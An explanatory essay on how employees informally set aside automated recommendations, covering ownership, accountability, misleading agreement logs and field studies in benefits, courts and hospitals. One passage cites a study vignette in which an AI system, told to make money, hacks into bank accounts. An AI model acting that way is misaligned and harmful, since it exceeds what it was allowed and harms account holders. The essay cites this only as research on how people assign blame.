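# Informal override of automated recommendations in organisations where nobody owns the output

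## What informal overrides are, and what it means to own a recommendation

An informal override happens when an employee sets aside a computer system's recommendation without leaving a record of the disagreement. The recommendation may concern a loan, a patient, a benefit claim or a stock order. The employee settles the matter by telephone, in a private spreadsheet, or by altering the data until the system recommends something else. Researchers have described the practice in settings including courts, job centres and sales departments. Their explanations are that nobody is responsible for the recommendation, that it does not fit the work, or that staff want to keep their discretion and meet their targets.

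In an invented example, a city benefits office buys a system that scores every housing benefit claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of fraud or error. The system flags any claim above 70 for investigation, which delays payment by about six weeks. Ruth, a caseworker, opens a flagged claim from a hospital cleaner whose declared income tripled in March. She has seen this pattern before. The employer fell behind on wages and paid three months at once, so she thinks the flag is wrong.

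The flag is an automated recommendation, an output of a deployed system that proposes a decision or ranks cases, and that a person may accept or reject. Ruth is the user, the employee who receives the recommendation and acts on the case. The office is the deploying organisation because it uses the system, whether it built or bought it. If the office had first tried the system on one team for three months, that limited trial would have been a pilot.

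### Recorded and informal overrides

Ruth's screen has a "disagree" button that opens a form asking for a reason and sends the case to a quality team. If she fills in the form, she makes a recorded override, which is a rejection made through the procedure provided for it, leaving a record that others can review. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) describes a similar procedure in Virginia, where pretrial officers advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial. An officer who disagrees with the risk assessment enters a different recommendation in the state's case management system and writes a short justification for the court.

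An organisation can have a procedure that its staff don't feel free to use. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) examined a county system that scores homeless people for housing. Workers who thought a score was wrong could use an alternative version of it or file a request to prioritise the person, but they told the researchers they met discouragement when they did.

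Ruth can also get the cleaner paid without touching the button. That is an informal override, and the route she uses instead, such as a call, a spreadsheet or a word with a senior colleague, is a parallel channel. In practice, an override counts as recorded if a reviewer who was not there could learn from the organisation's own records that somebody rejected the recommendation, and as informal if they could not.

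Existing terms do not separate informal overrides from other rejections of recommendations. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) notes that operations researchers speak of partial adherence, discretion, overriding or deviation. Those words cover rejections with and without a trace. Information systems researchers usually speak of a "workaround", which Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, defines as a goal-driven change to a work system that gets past an obstacle, a rule or an expectation. That definition is broad enough to include a hotel manager who pays for a private network connection because the company's own is too restrictive. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, showed that researchers have sometimes used the word for different phenomena, so findings about workarounds do not necessarily apply to recommendations.

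Riley, who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, gives the closest definition. It counts as an override anything officers do to shape the inputs or outputs of a risk assessment. Riley describes these acts by their formality (how far rules or conventions govern the act), traceability (whether a record points to a particular officer), observability (who witnesses it) and enforceability (whether it breaks an explicit rule). In these terms, an informal override is one that lacks traceability, whether or not it breaks a rule.

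### Five forms

The simplest informal override is to ignore the output. Ruth leaves the flag unopened and pays the claim as she would have before the system arrived. Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York and studied four criminal courts. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) reports her finding that many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk tools their courts had adopted, and that some journalists avoided their newsroom's traffic software on principle. The courts are the better evidence here because traffic statistics don't recommend a decision. Christin's own paper, *Algorithms in practice*, lists foot-dragging, gaming and open critique as ways both professions limited the effect of algorithms.

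Ruth could instead change the inputs. If she spreads the cleaner's back pay over the three months it covers, the score falls to 55 and the flag disappears. One pretrial officer told Riley about doing much the same with borderline defendants. The officer went back to the entries on employment and drug history, changed them to see how the result changed, and sometimes kept the new result if it seemed legitimate. Alter collects similar cases from systems that block actions rather than recommend them, such as call-centre staff who enter dummy data to get an insurance quote, and nursing-home staff who enter several small doses to get past a limit on one large dose.

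How much editing this takes depends on the scoring. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a 24-question profiling tool to sort unemployed people into three groups. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska analysed the scoring in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, after an activist foundation won its release in court. Each answer carried 0 to 8 points. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third. In practice, the third profile closed off most job programmes. Suppose someone scored 62 points, including 8 for answering that they had registered mainly to obtain a pre-retirement benefit. If the counsellor ticked "help getting work" instead, worth 0, the total would drop to 54 and the person would move from the third profile to the second.

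Not every choice about inputs is an override. Ruth's edit arguably makes the data more accurate, and a user who has to interpret an ambiguous answer before any recommendation exists has not overridden anything. The Polish questionnaire offered 22 possible obstacles to taking up work, but homelessness was not among them, so some counsellors interpreted the client's situation by ticking "too much competition" or "health restrictions" as the nearest match. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A counsellor who picks answers to get a result they already want has informally overridden the tool.

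People can also override a recommendation less visibly by using a private tool. Ruth keeps a spreadsheet of local employers that pay late, and she follows the spreadsheet when it conflicts with the flag. Alter uses the term "shadow systems" for the private paper records, spreadsheets and databases that employees maintain to get round the limits of official software. The term covers record-keeping in general, so Alter's account shows that such tools exist but gives little indication of how often they displace a recommendation.

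Ruth can also ring an investigator she knows, who agrees to close the file when it arrives. Riley found staff using similar relationships in pretrial agencies that had no formal override procedure. The head of one service attended the judges' meetings, brought cake, and found a way to add her supervisors' written narratives to the case papers. These narratives are a borderline case of informal override, because judges can read them but they won't appear in a count of overrides. Virginia has a similar borderline case. State guidelines tell officers to override no more than 15 percent of recommendations, but officers can describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without entering an override, which Riley notes is one way round the cap.

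The last form of informal override is to accept the output on screen and do something else. Ruth presses "accept", which opens an investigation, and the same afternoon she releases the cleaner's money under an emergency payment code. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) summarises a two-year field study of a telecoms company that gave its account managers an algorithm for finding sales opportunities. The account managers said they used it but made little use of it. The study, *Make Way for the Algorithms*, calls this symbolic conformity. Senior management took the apparent uptake for success, fully implemented the technology, and eventually made the account managers redundant.

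### Three hard cases

Doctors sometimes click alerts away without reading them. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) analysed 66,049 alerts at a Singapore hospital campus that reminded doctors to reassess patients whose urinary catheters had been in place for a long time. Doctors could order removal, give a reason for keeping the catheter, or dismiss the alert. They dismissed 91.2 percent of the alerts. They dismissed 72.5 percent within three seconds and about 13 percent within one second, which is hardly long enough to read them.

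The researchers put this down partly to habit, which they modelled as a number between 0 and 1 that moves after every response:

H(next) = H(now) + α × (response − H(now))

The response counts as 1 for a dismissal and 0 for anything else, and α sets how fast the habit forms. Higher habit strength was associated with higher odds of dismissing the next alert. But a quick dismissal does not prove thoughtlessness, because a doctor who has already read the alert doesn't need to read it again. A dismissed alert came back each time the doctor opened the patient's record, and the average doctor saw it about eight times for the same patient.

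A person can override a recommendation only after taking it in. Alter likewise excludes inattention and accidents from workarounds, because they serve no goal. A doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it has therefore not overridden it. That dismissal is the counterpart of unexamined approval, which means accepting a recommendation without checking it. A doctor who reads the alert, thinks it wrong and dismisses it to avoid typing a reason has made an informal override. Both dismissals leave the same entry in the hospital's data.

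Next, suppose that the rules let Ruth's manager decide any claim either way, with no form to fill in. Paying a flagged claim breaks no rule, but it may still be an informal override. If the office keeps both the flag and the manager's decision, a reviewer can see that they differ, though not why. If the office deletes flags once a claim closes, no record of the override remains. Permission matters because it affects how freely the manager can override. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models overrides as a finite budget, where each one used today leaves less capacity for tomorrow and may draw scrutiny. A manager whose overrides nobody counts avoids that scrutiny, though scarce places or funds may still limit what the manager can do.

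The third case is an employee who pastes a claim into a chatbot that the office has not approved. Whether this is an informal override depends on what the employee does next. If the chatbot advises payment and the employee pays without recording any disagreement with the flag, that is an informal override, with the chatbot serving as a parallel channel much like Ruth's spreadsheet. If the employee follows the flag and only has the chatbot draft a letter, this breaches the office's software policy and perhaps the claimant's privacy, but it is not an override. An employee who presses "disagree" and copies in the chatbot's reasoning has recorded the override without disclosing where the reasoning came from.

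### Four tests of ownership

Ruth may want to tell somebody that the system misreads back pay. The person to tell is the recommendation's owner, if it has one. An owner is an identifiable person who answers for a system's outputs in use and has the authority, knowledge and time to correct or withdraw them. This definition has four tests.

- Staff can name the person.
- The person must answer for the output when others question it.
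- The person can change the output or withdraw it.
- The person knows enough about the system and the work to do so sensibly, and has the time.

Nobody in the benefits office owns the recommendation, even though everyone is doing the job they were hired for. Several people pass some of the four tests, but none passes all of them. The analyst who set the threshold at 70 understands it and could change it in an afternoon, but has moved on to other projects, and nobody asks the analyst to explain a flag. The head of digital services signs the licence invoice but knows little about housing benefit. The director answers to the city council and could switch the system off, but has never seen how the system produces a score and has no time to learn. Ruth answers for her decision on the cleaner's claim but cannot change the threshold.

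*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) similarly defines human intervention as mediation of an algorithm's output by someone with the competence and authority to change it. Ruth may meet that standard for one claim, but an owner has to meet it for the system's outputs as a class, including the next hundred claims that involve back pay.

Accountability is a narrower idea than ownership. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by Bovens, treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever is entitled to an explanation, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. Bovens lists seven elements: the actor and forum have a relationship; the actor has an obligation; the obligation is to explain and justify; the explanation covers the actor's own conduct; the forum can ask questions; the forum can pass judgement; and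 the actor may face consequences.

Scholars dispute whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens replies that the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes any, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and they can be rewards. Bovens also does not count transparency as accountability, since published information need not come under the scrutiny of any particular forum. For example, the supplier of the benefits system provides transparency by posting monthly accuracy figures on a web page. A named official is held accountable when they have to explain those figures to a committee that can question and reprimand them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* condenses the relationship into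 three steps (answering, debate and judgement, consequences) without changing its substance.

Accountability meets only the test that someone must answer. Bovens's actor can be an organisation, so the benefits office as a whole may be accountable to an ombudsman for its wrong flags while nobody inside it can correct them. The analyst is in the reverse position, able to alter every flag in the city but answerable to no forum. Riley came across an agency that no longer answered for its recommendations at all. Prosecutors had been blaming its officers personally for what the risk assessment recommended, so the agency added a disclaimer to every report saying that the recommendations were auto-generated and did not reflect the opinion of anyone who worked there.

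Causal responsibility, legal liability and control of the software budget are easy to mistake for ownership. An owner may also have any of these, but they are not what makes someone the owner. Everyone whose actions contributed to an outcome is causally responsible for it. For the cleaner's late payment, that includes the employer, the supplier, the analyst and Ruth. Theorists call the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when so many people contributed the problem of many hands. Legal liability determines who must compensate the cleaner or pay a penalty. That may well be the city, even though the city as an institution does not review scores. The budget holder can decline to renew the software contract next spring, but that would not affect a claim flagged this morning.

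### Why logs mislead

Suppose the system in Ruth's office makes 1,000 recommendations in a month. Caseworkers follow 800, override 40 on record and override 160 informally. A dashboard that counts everything except recorded overrides as agreement will show 96 percent agreement, when the true rate is 80 percent. It leaves out 160 of the 200 overrides, or four in five.

In general, with N recommendations, r recorded overrides and i informal ones:

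- logged agreement = (N − r) / N
- true agreement = (N − r − i) / N
- invisible share of overrides = i / (r + i)

The first formula leaves out informal overrides. Suppose the office makes the "disagree" form longer, and 30 of the 40 recorded overrides move to the telephone. Logged agreement rises to 99 percent, while true agreement stays at 80 percent. A manager watching the dashboard would conclude that staff had come to trust the system. Even the 80 percent is only the share of recommendations that staff followed, and they will have approved some of those without examining them. Changed inputs can also inflate logged agreement. When Ruth re-enters the back pay, the system produces a new result, she accepts it, and the log gains an agreement unless it also keeps the original flag.

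Karl Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and safeguarding, makes the same point about AI-drafted case notes in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*. Hopkins argues that staff who quietly fix a tool's mistakes can make it look reliable, so a low count of recorded errors is little evidence that the tool works well. This is a practitioner's argument, without measurements.

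Logs can also overstate disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 firings of an alert about blood pressure in kidney patients, or 59.6 percent. In 650 of the 742, they were postponing a decision, since the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said that they dismissed the alert when the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis, in which case they agreed with the alert. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of a Korean emergency department, used a database that did not record reasons for overrides, and the researchers could not judge whether the overrides were appropriate. Finer categories help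 a little. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* counts ignored alerts (5.45 percent) separately but still combines overridden and dismissed ones (83.23 percent).

The Polish job centres show how hard a real log is to interpret. Counsellors could change the profile the tool assigned, and nearly half did so at least once, yet they changed only 0.58 percent of all profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, attribute the reluctance partly to the procedure. Counsellors had to justify a change in writing, the ministry could inspect it, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors.

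If the log is read as a measure of agreement, counsellors agreed with 99.4 percent of profiles. But counsellors also chose how to phrase the questions, which ones to skip and which box an answer belonged in, and none of this was visible in the software. Most interviews in 2015 lasted no more than four minutes, or about 15 seconds per required question. A counsellor who agreed with a profile, one who never considered it, and one who had steered the answers towards it beforehand would all have left the same entry in the log.

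## The view that people bypass recommendations because nobody answers for them

Ruth has a form for disagreeing with a flag, but she phones an investigator instead. One explanation is that nobody would act on the form. According to this ownership explanation, staff set recommendations aside informally because no identifiable person answers for them.

The argument has four steps. Several people each control part of the system, so none of them can both judge an objection and act on it. The decision still carries the user's name. When the user questions a recommendation, nobody answers. The user therefore turns to a side route, which is faster than the official procedure and attracts less blame. The explanation needs all four steps. For example, an office with a dozen suppliers and contractors might still answer Ruth's objections within the hour, and she would then have little reason to pick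 up the telephone.

### Many hands

When the system in the benefits office wrongly flags the cleaner, everyone involved can truthfully point to somebody else. The supplier trained the model without seeing how the hospital's contractors pay their staff. The analyst accepted the scores without question, and Ruth's manager, who set a weekly target for clearing flagged claims, assumed the analyst had checked them.

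The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson argued that two common solutions, blaming the hierarchy and blaming the whole group, both distort what responsibility means. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson sets two conditions for holding an individual responsible. The person's act or omission must have helped cause the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In a large organisation, the people who know about a defect may not be the ones with the power to fix it. That describes Ruth's office fairly well, since the director, who has the power, has never heard of the trouble with back pay.

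Thompson argues that individual officials can still be responsible. They often plead that someone else would have done the same thing in their place, but Thompson rejects this excuse because if it cleared one of them, it would clear all of them. He also rejects ignorance as an excuse when a competent official should have expected mistakes of that kind. A patient investigator could therefore probably work out who should have caught the back-pay error. But Ruth is a caseworker with a queue of claims, and she can't hold an inquiry each time a flag looks wrong. For the ownership explanation to hold, it is enough that she can't easily find out who is responsible.

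The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computer systems in 1996. She returned to it as one of the authors when Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, examined how her argument applies to machine learning. Nissenbaum had found many hands at four levels:

- No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions.
- Separate groups write separate parts of a program, often using code from elsewhere.
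- Each program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable.
- When a system fails, it can be hard to tell a hardware fault from a software fault.

Machine learning involves more people. One group turns a practical problem into a prediction task, others choose and train the model, and others monitor it after release. Developers also often start from a model that another company trained for general use. If that model handles irregular wages badly, the fault may predate the benefits system, and it may be unclear who should have checked that the model suited benefit claims. Cooper and colleagues argue that accountability is hard to locate, but they regard tracing such faults as a technical problem that people can solve.

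Nissenbaum also warned that developers can avoid blame by treating bugs as inevitable. Machine learning makes this easier because every such model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is expected to be 94 percent accurate. As long as it reaches that figure, its developers can describe any particular mistake as expected. The supplier of Ruth's system could likewise dismiss the cleaner's flag as an expected error. Ruth might be right about the claim and still give the supplier no reason to act. Her real complaint is that the system repeatedly misreads back pay, and the overall error rate doesn't show whether that is true.

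### The name on the decision

The ownership explanation also has to show that blame for a wrong decision tends to settle on the user. Otherwise, having many hands involved could protect Ruth too, since she would have little to fear if nobody could work out who was responsible.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a reason to hold this view. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person, usually the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation.

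One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on an auxiliary tank, wrongly concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but chose not to shut the reactor down. News reports still focused on human error. Elish finds a similar mismatch in aviation, where software controls most of a flight but a US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft.

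Blame sometimes falls on the computer and its manufacturer instead, as it did in the press and in lawsuits after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who reported pain. The facts also emerged slowly, and investigators had identified the manufacturer's fault before the story became public. Unlike the technicians, Ruth sees the flag and has a button for rejecting it, so it will look as though she could have prevented the mistake, as it did with the reactor operators. But Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after highly publicised accidents, and a late benefit payment seldom makes the news.

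Experiments on blame give mixed support. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a bank employee working with either an AI system or a colleague, whose team had made a mistake with a loan, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the stories indicated which of them was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants assigned the employee between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system. This held even when they imagined themselves as the employee. In one study, they rated their own responsibility at 48 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI systems have less autonomy than people.

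*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a different story. Its 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They rated the AI system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. That system chose the harmful method and carried it out, whereas a system that only recommends leaves the last step to an employee. The lending studies are therefore probably the better guide to Ruth's position. Neither set of experiments measured whether people who expect blame override recommendations.

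In interviews, health professionals tend to expect that they will be responsible. Most AI experts and most clinicians in *Bridging perspectives* thought the clinician should have final responsibility for a decision. A doctor in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* said, "I'm the one signing the treatment orders", and asked how much of the blame for wrong advice would fall on the developers. Clinicians in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* were less certain who would be responsible for an incorrect output, and described gaps in training and institutional support.

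Fear of blame can also lead people to follow a recommendation. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of 20 interviewees worried about the legal implications of not following an AI tool, while 2 thought such tools could help them document and justify their decisions. A worried clinician might follow the tool for protection, or reject its advice and leave the rejection out of the record. The choice depends partly on what happens to objections after people raise them.

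### Objections without an answer

A study at a Boston hospital shows how objections can get lost. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital about the alerts that pop up in electronic patient records. Fifteen were clinicians who received the alerts, and the other seven helped to approve, design or maintain them.

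The hospital often added alerts after a safety incident or a new regulation. A doctor who helped design them complained that the person who had requested an alert "is not there" to explain what problem it should solve or who needs to see it. Most of the hospital's current alerts came in a bundle from outside vendors, so many may never have had a requester inside the hospital.

Changing an alert could take months. An information systems employee described taking a question to a committee that would not meet for another month and might then refer it to a second group or to the chief medical officer's office. Each month, the information systems team also reviewed the alerts that clinicians almost never accepted, usually 1 percent of the time or less. It took some of these back to the committees that had approved them, which were often reluctant to retire them. As a result, the hospital retired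 zero to two alerts a month out of thousands, and even at two a month, removing 500 useless alerts would take more than 20 years.

Clinicians had few ways to press for faster changes. The main one was a comment box, and one interviewee described the comments as mostly angry. A clinician told Khan and Schnipper that doctors sometimes wrote to the pharmacy to explain why they had overridden an allergy alert, but the alert came back anyway. That gives doctors little incentive to write again. A high rejection rate did not necessarily prompt a review either. The wider information systems administration judged an alert by whether it fired as designed, and the information systems employee considered 20 percent acceptance "really good".

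All this fits the ownership explanation, but the clinicians themselves mostly blamed false alarms. Lack of ownership could still be the underlying cause if false alarms persist because nobody removes them. That is plausible for an alert about an allergy the patient does not have, but less convincing for alerts that were deliberately made too sensitive. Interviewees reported that safety leaders preferred too many alerts to too few, and an owner with the same priorities would have kept those alerts. The hospital also had governance committees of doctors, nurses and pharmacists that reviewed new alerts, which interviewees considered a strength.

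The sample may also be unusual. The researchers emailed about 444 clinicians, but only four volunteered, and the other eleven were found through colleagues' suggestions. The interviews concern alerts and how the hospital manages them, and do not show how often clinicians dismissed an alert and then settled the matter through a parallel channel.

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts in medicine, clinical informatics, computer science, law and ethics. Nearly all discussed how AI models can deteriorate as patients, equipment and medical practice change, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining the models. They call this a responsibility vacuum, meaning that several professions are involved but none claims the work.

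When the researchers asked who should monitor the models, interviewees often suggested somebody else. One computer scientist said that it was not a machine learning researcher's role, that the hospital's IT team was already overwhelmed by old software, and that no existing role was a natural fit. That usually leaves doctors, but a legal expert compared relying on them to taking every player except the goalkeeper off a soccer field.

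Owens and colleagues argue that the lack of an owner is partly deliberate. Institutions are not always liable for harms they did not know about, so they may prefer not to look. If that is right, they have a reason not to appoint an owner, whose job would be to find out about failures.

One interviewee also described how a pattern of errors can go unnoticed. A nurse sees a tool fail for a particular kind of patient, another nurse sees the same failure months later, and each thinks it is a one-off. Informal overrides would make such a pattern harder to find, because each nurse would correct the case at hand and leave no record for anyone to compare.

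A computer scientist in the study, who had worked in a medical institution's IT department, recalled that a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before anyone noticed, and then only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. This is one person's recollection, and the system may not have been an AI model. The story is good evidence that nobody was checking the outputs, but poor evidence that missing ownership leads to bypassing, since staff who did not notice the errors had presumably kept using the results. Some interviewees also described clinical staff who spotted faults and reported them to developers, so people do sometimes object officially even when nobody owns the system.

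### What each route costs the user

A simple model shows how these conditions could make an informal override the user's best choice. Suppose Ruth has a doubtful claim and cares only about her own time. She can follow the flag, record an override or make an informal one. The cost of each route, in minutes, is:

cost = time spent now + (chance of trouble later × time spent answering for it)

Trouble means that the decision turns out to be wrong and somebody asks Ruth about it. Blame is hard to measure, so the model counts only the time she would spend explaining herself in emails and meetings. All the numbers are invented.

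If Ruth follows the flag, she spends no extra time now, but because the claim is doubtful, there is a 10 percent chance of trouble. She would then spend 40 minutes explaining a score that she did not produce and that nobody else will explain. Rejecting the flag lowers the chance of trouble to 5 percent, because she knows about late wages. Rejecting it on the official form takes three minutes, and if she is wrong she still spends 40 minutes explaining, because the form shows that she rejected the recommendation. Rejecting it by telephone takes one minute, and if she is wrong she spends only 20 minutes, because her disagreement isn't recorded and the investigator shares the explaining.

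Now suppose the office appoints an owner who answers for the flags and replies quickly. The owner does half of the explaining when Ruth follows a flag or records an override, so her share falls to 20 minutes. Ruth can also report a problem in one line, which takes 30 seconds. The informal route takes as long as before.

The last column of the table shows a worse case, in which the owner is just as quick but dislikes disagreement and calls Ruth in for five minutes after every recorded override.

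| Route | No owner | Owner who shares blame and answers quickly | Owner who punishes overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the flag | 0.10 × 40 = 4 | 0.10 × 20 = 2 | 0.10 × 20 = 2 |
| Recorded override | 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 5 | 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5 | 5 + 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 6.5 |
| Informal override | 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 | 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 | 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 |

When the output has no owner, the telephone call is Ruth's quickest route. It saves her three minutes compared with the form, or an hour a week if she has 20 doubtful claims. A helpful owner makes the recorded override the quickest. A punitive owner makes it the slowest again, and even a 30-second reprimand would remove its advantage. The punitive owner might pass all four tests of ownership, so appointing an owner does not guarantee that staff will record their disagreements. The Polish job centres, where changing a profile meant extra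 paperwork and possible scrutiny, may have had a similar problem.

The helpful owner has to both reply quickly and share the blame. If the owner replies quickly but leaves Ruth with all the blame, a recorded override comes to 0.5 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.5 minutes, which is still more than the call. If the owner shares the blame but keeps the three-minute form, it comes to 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 4 minutes. On these numbers, Ruth's behaviour would not change if an office only shortened its form or only put a manager's name on the system.

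The no-owner column also shows that following the flag is easier than recording an override. If Ruth had no investigator to call, she would follow the recommendation. Missing ownership therefore leads to informal overrides only where staff have a parallel channel. Elsewhere, it could lead staff to approve recommendations without examining them.

The result does not depend much on the assumption that an informal override attracts less blame. Suppose the office finds out about the call and takes a harsher view of it because Ruth went around the procedure. Without an owner, the call still takes her the least time until explaining it would take 60 minutes instead of 20. Beyond that point she would follow the flag rather than use the form, since the form takes five minutes and following the flag takes four. Punishing informal overrides more severely would make Ruth more obedient, but the office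 would learn nothing about back pay.

The model leaves out the cleaner, who would wait six weeks for the money, and the chance that an objection leads to a repair. Suppose ten of Ruth's doubtful claims each week involve back pay, and she spends two minutes on a call about each. If the owner corrected the fault, she would save 20 minutes a week. Even a 5 percent chance that her report leads to the correction would save her an average of one minute for every week she would otherwise have kept calling. That benefit disappears if there is nobody to make the correction. This may be the strongest reason to expect ownership to matter, because it applies even to staff who don't fear blame.

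### Whether missing ownership is the cause

No published study appears to have varied whether a recommendation has an owner and then measured informal overrides. Studies by Khan and Schnipper and by Owens and colleagues document conditions that the explanation requires, such as absent requesters and monitoring that nobody has claimed. Neither compares systems with and without owners, so neither can show that ownership changes what staff do.

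Without such a comparison, other causes are hard to rule out. An organisation that neglects to appoint an owner may also buy poor systems and give staff too little time to use them, and either could on its own lead staff to bypass recommendations. Bypassing could also be the reason nobody owns the output. If caseworkers quietly correct every bad flag, few complaints reach the director, who sees no reason to put anyone in charge.

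Some indirect evidence comes from a master's thesis on Chile's Institute of Social Services, which uses algorithms to decide who is eligible for pensions and other benefits. In *Of rules and trust*, Galdames (2023) interviewed officials at several levels of the institute and expected those more aware of their own accountability to favour the algorithms less. Unclear authority over the algorithms contributed to blame avoidance, as the ownership explanation suggests. But the officials who felt most accountable were the ones who favoured using the algorithms to automate decisions.

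Galdames proposes trust as the explanation. Strict evaluations and audits may reassure officials that somebody is holding the algorithm to account on their behalf, even if they cannot see how it works. If so, an owner could make staff more willing to accept recommendations without ever answering their objections. However, the thesis studied officials' attitudes towards the algorithms, and people who speak well of a system may still work around it, as the telecoms account managers did.

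## The view that people bypass recommendations that do not fit their work

Ruth telephones the investigator both because nobody would act on her form and because the flag on the cleaner's claim is wrong. According to the poor-fit explanation, which focuses on errors like this one, staff set recommendations aside because they are wrong, late or irrelevant, or don't account for local facts, and staff would do so whoever owned the system.

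A flag can fail Ruth in any of these ways. It is wrong if the system treats three months' back pay as a rise in income. It is late if it appears after she has confirmed the wages with the employer. It is irrelevant if it recommends a fraud investigation when the only open question is the cleaner's rent. It misses local facts because the system has no data on which employers pay late, whereas Ruth has a spreadsheet of them. In each case, a conscientious caseworker would not follow the flag.

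Ruth's costs show how much of her behaviour poor fit can explain. In the invented office without an owner, a call takes her 2 minutes on average and following a doubtful flag takes 4. If p is the chance that following a flag leads to trouble, which costs her 40 minutes, following is quicker than calling when:

p × 40 < 2, or p < 0.05

Suppose the supplier corrects the back-pay fault and p falls to 2 percent. Following a flag would then take 0.8 minutes on average, and Ruth would stop calling even though the office still had no owner. But the official form takes her 5 minutes, which is longer than the call regardless of the flag's quality. Poor fit therefore better explains why Ruth rejects a recommendation than why she leaves no record. The exception is a recommendation so useless that nobody would bother to record a disagreement with it.

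### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

Judges in Pennsylvania had a tool of that kind, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. In 2010, the state legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission, an agency that promotes fairer and more uniform sentences, to develop a risk assessment for sentencing, and the tool reached the courts in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about it, including 15 criminal court judges from five counties, three probation officers and several current and former Commission staff.

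The instrument adds up points for characteristics such as age, gender, earlier convictions and the type of offence. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The total, from 0 to 18, determines whether the defendant's risk of reconviction within three years of leaving prison is classed as low, typical or high.

Judges see a small text box on the sentencing guideline form instead of the total or the category. The box reads "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to find out more, usually by ordering a pre-sentence investigation report on the defendant's background. The Commission hoped these reports would help judges identify people suitable for alternative sentences.

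Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. In its own analysis, the Commission found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk assessment than their colleagues, so the neglect may be more widespread than her interviews suggest.

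The judges' most common reason for bypassing the instrument was that it was no use to them. Some ordered a report for every trial case, some only for serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half saw little value in the reports, which in many counties contain information a judge can get by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for another eight weeks because "some computer program said so". More than half would have preferred other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending.

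Many judges also knew little about the instrument. Several asked Pruss to show them where its recommendation appeared on the form. One rang a supervising judge during the interview, unable to believe the county was using such a tool. Judges worried about racial bias and about reducing a person to a number, but these were usually secondary reasons.

Pruss traces the neglect to three features of the organisations involved. First, county norms about pre-sentence reports varied, so the instrument was aimed at a habit most judges considered settled. Second, the Commission gradually removed the most controversial parts of the instrument in response to public opposition. Between 2017 and 2019 it had received more than 100 overwhelmingly negative testimonies, many about racial bias. An earlier version of the instrument had shown judges the risk score and a chart comparing the defendant with other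 people. Third, information flowed poorly to judges. One judge was attending an online training session in the background during the interview with Pruss.

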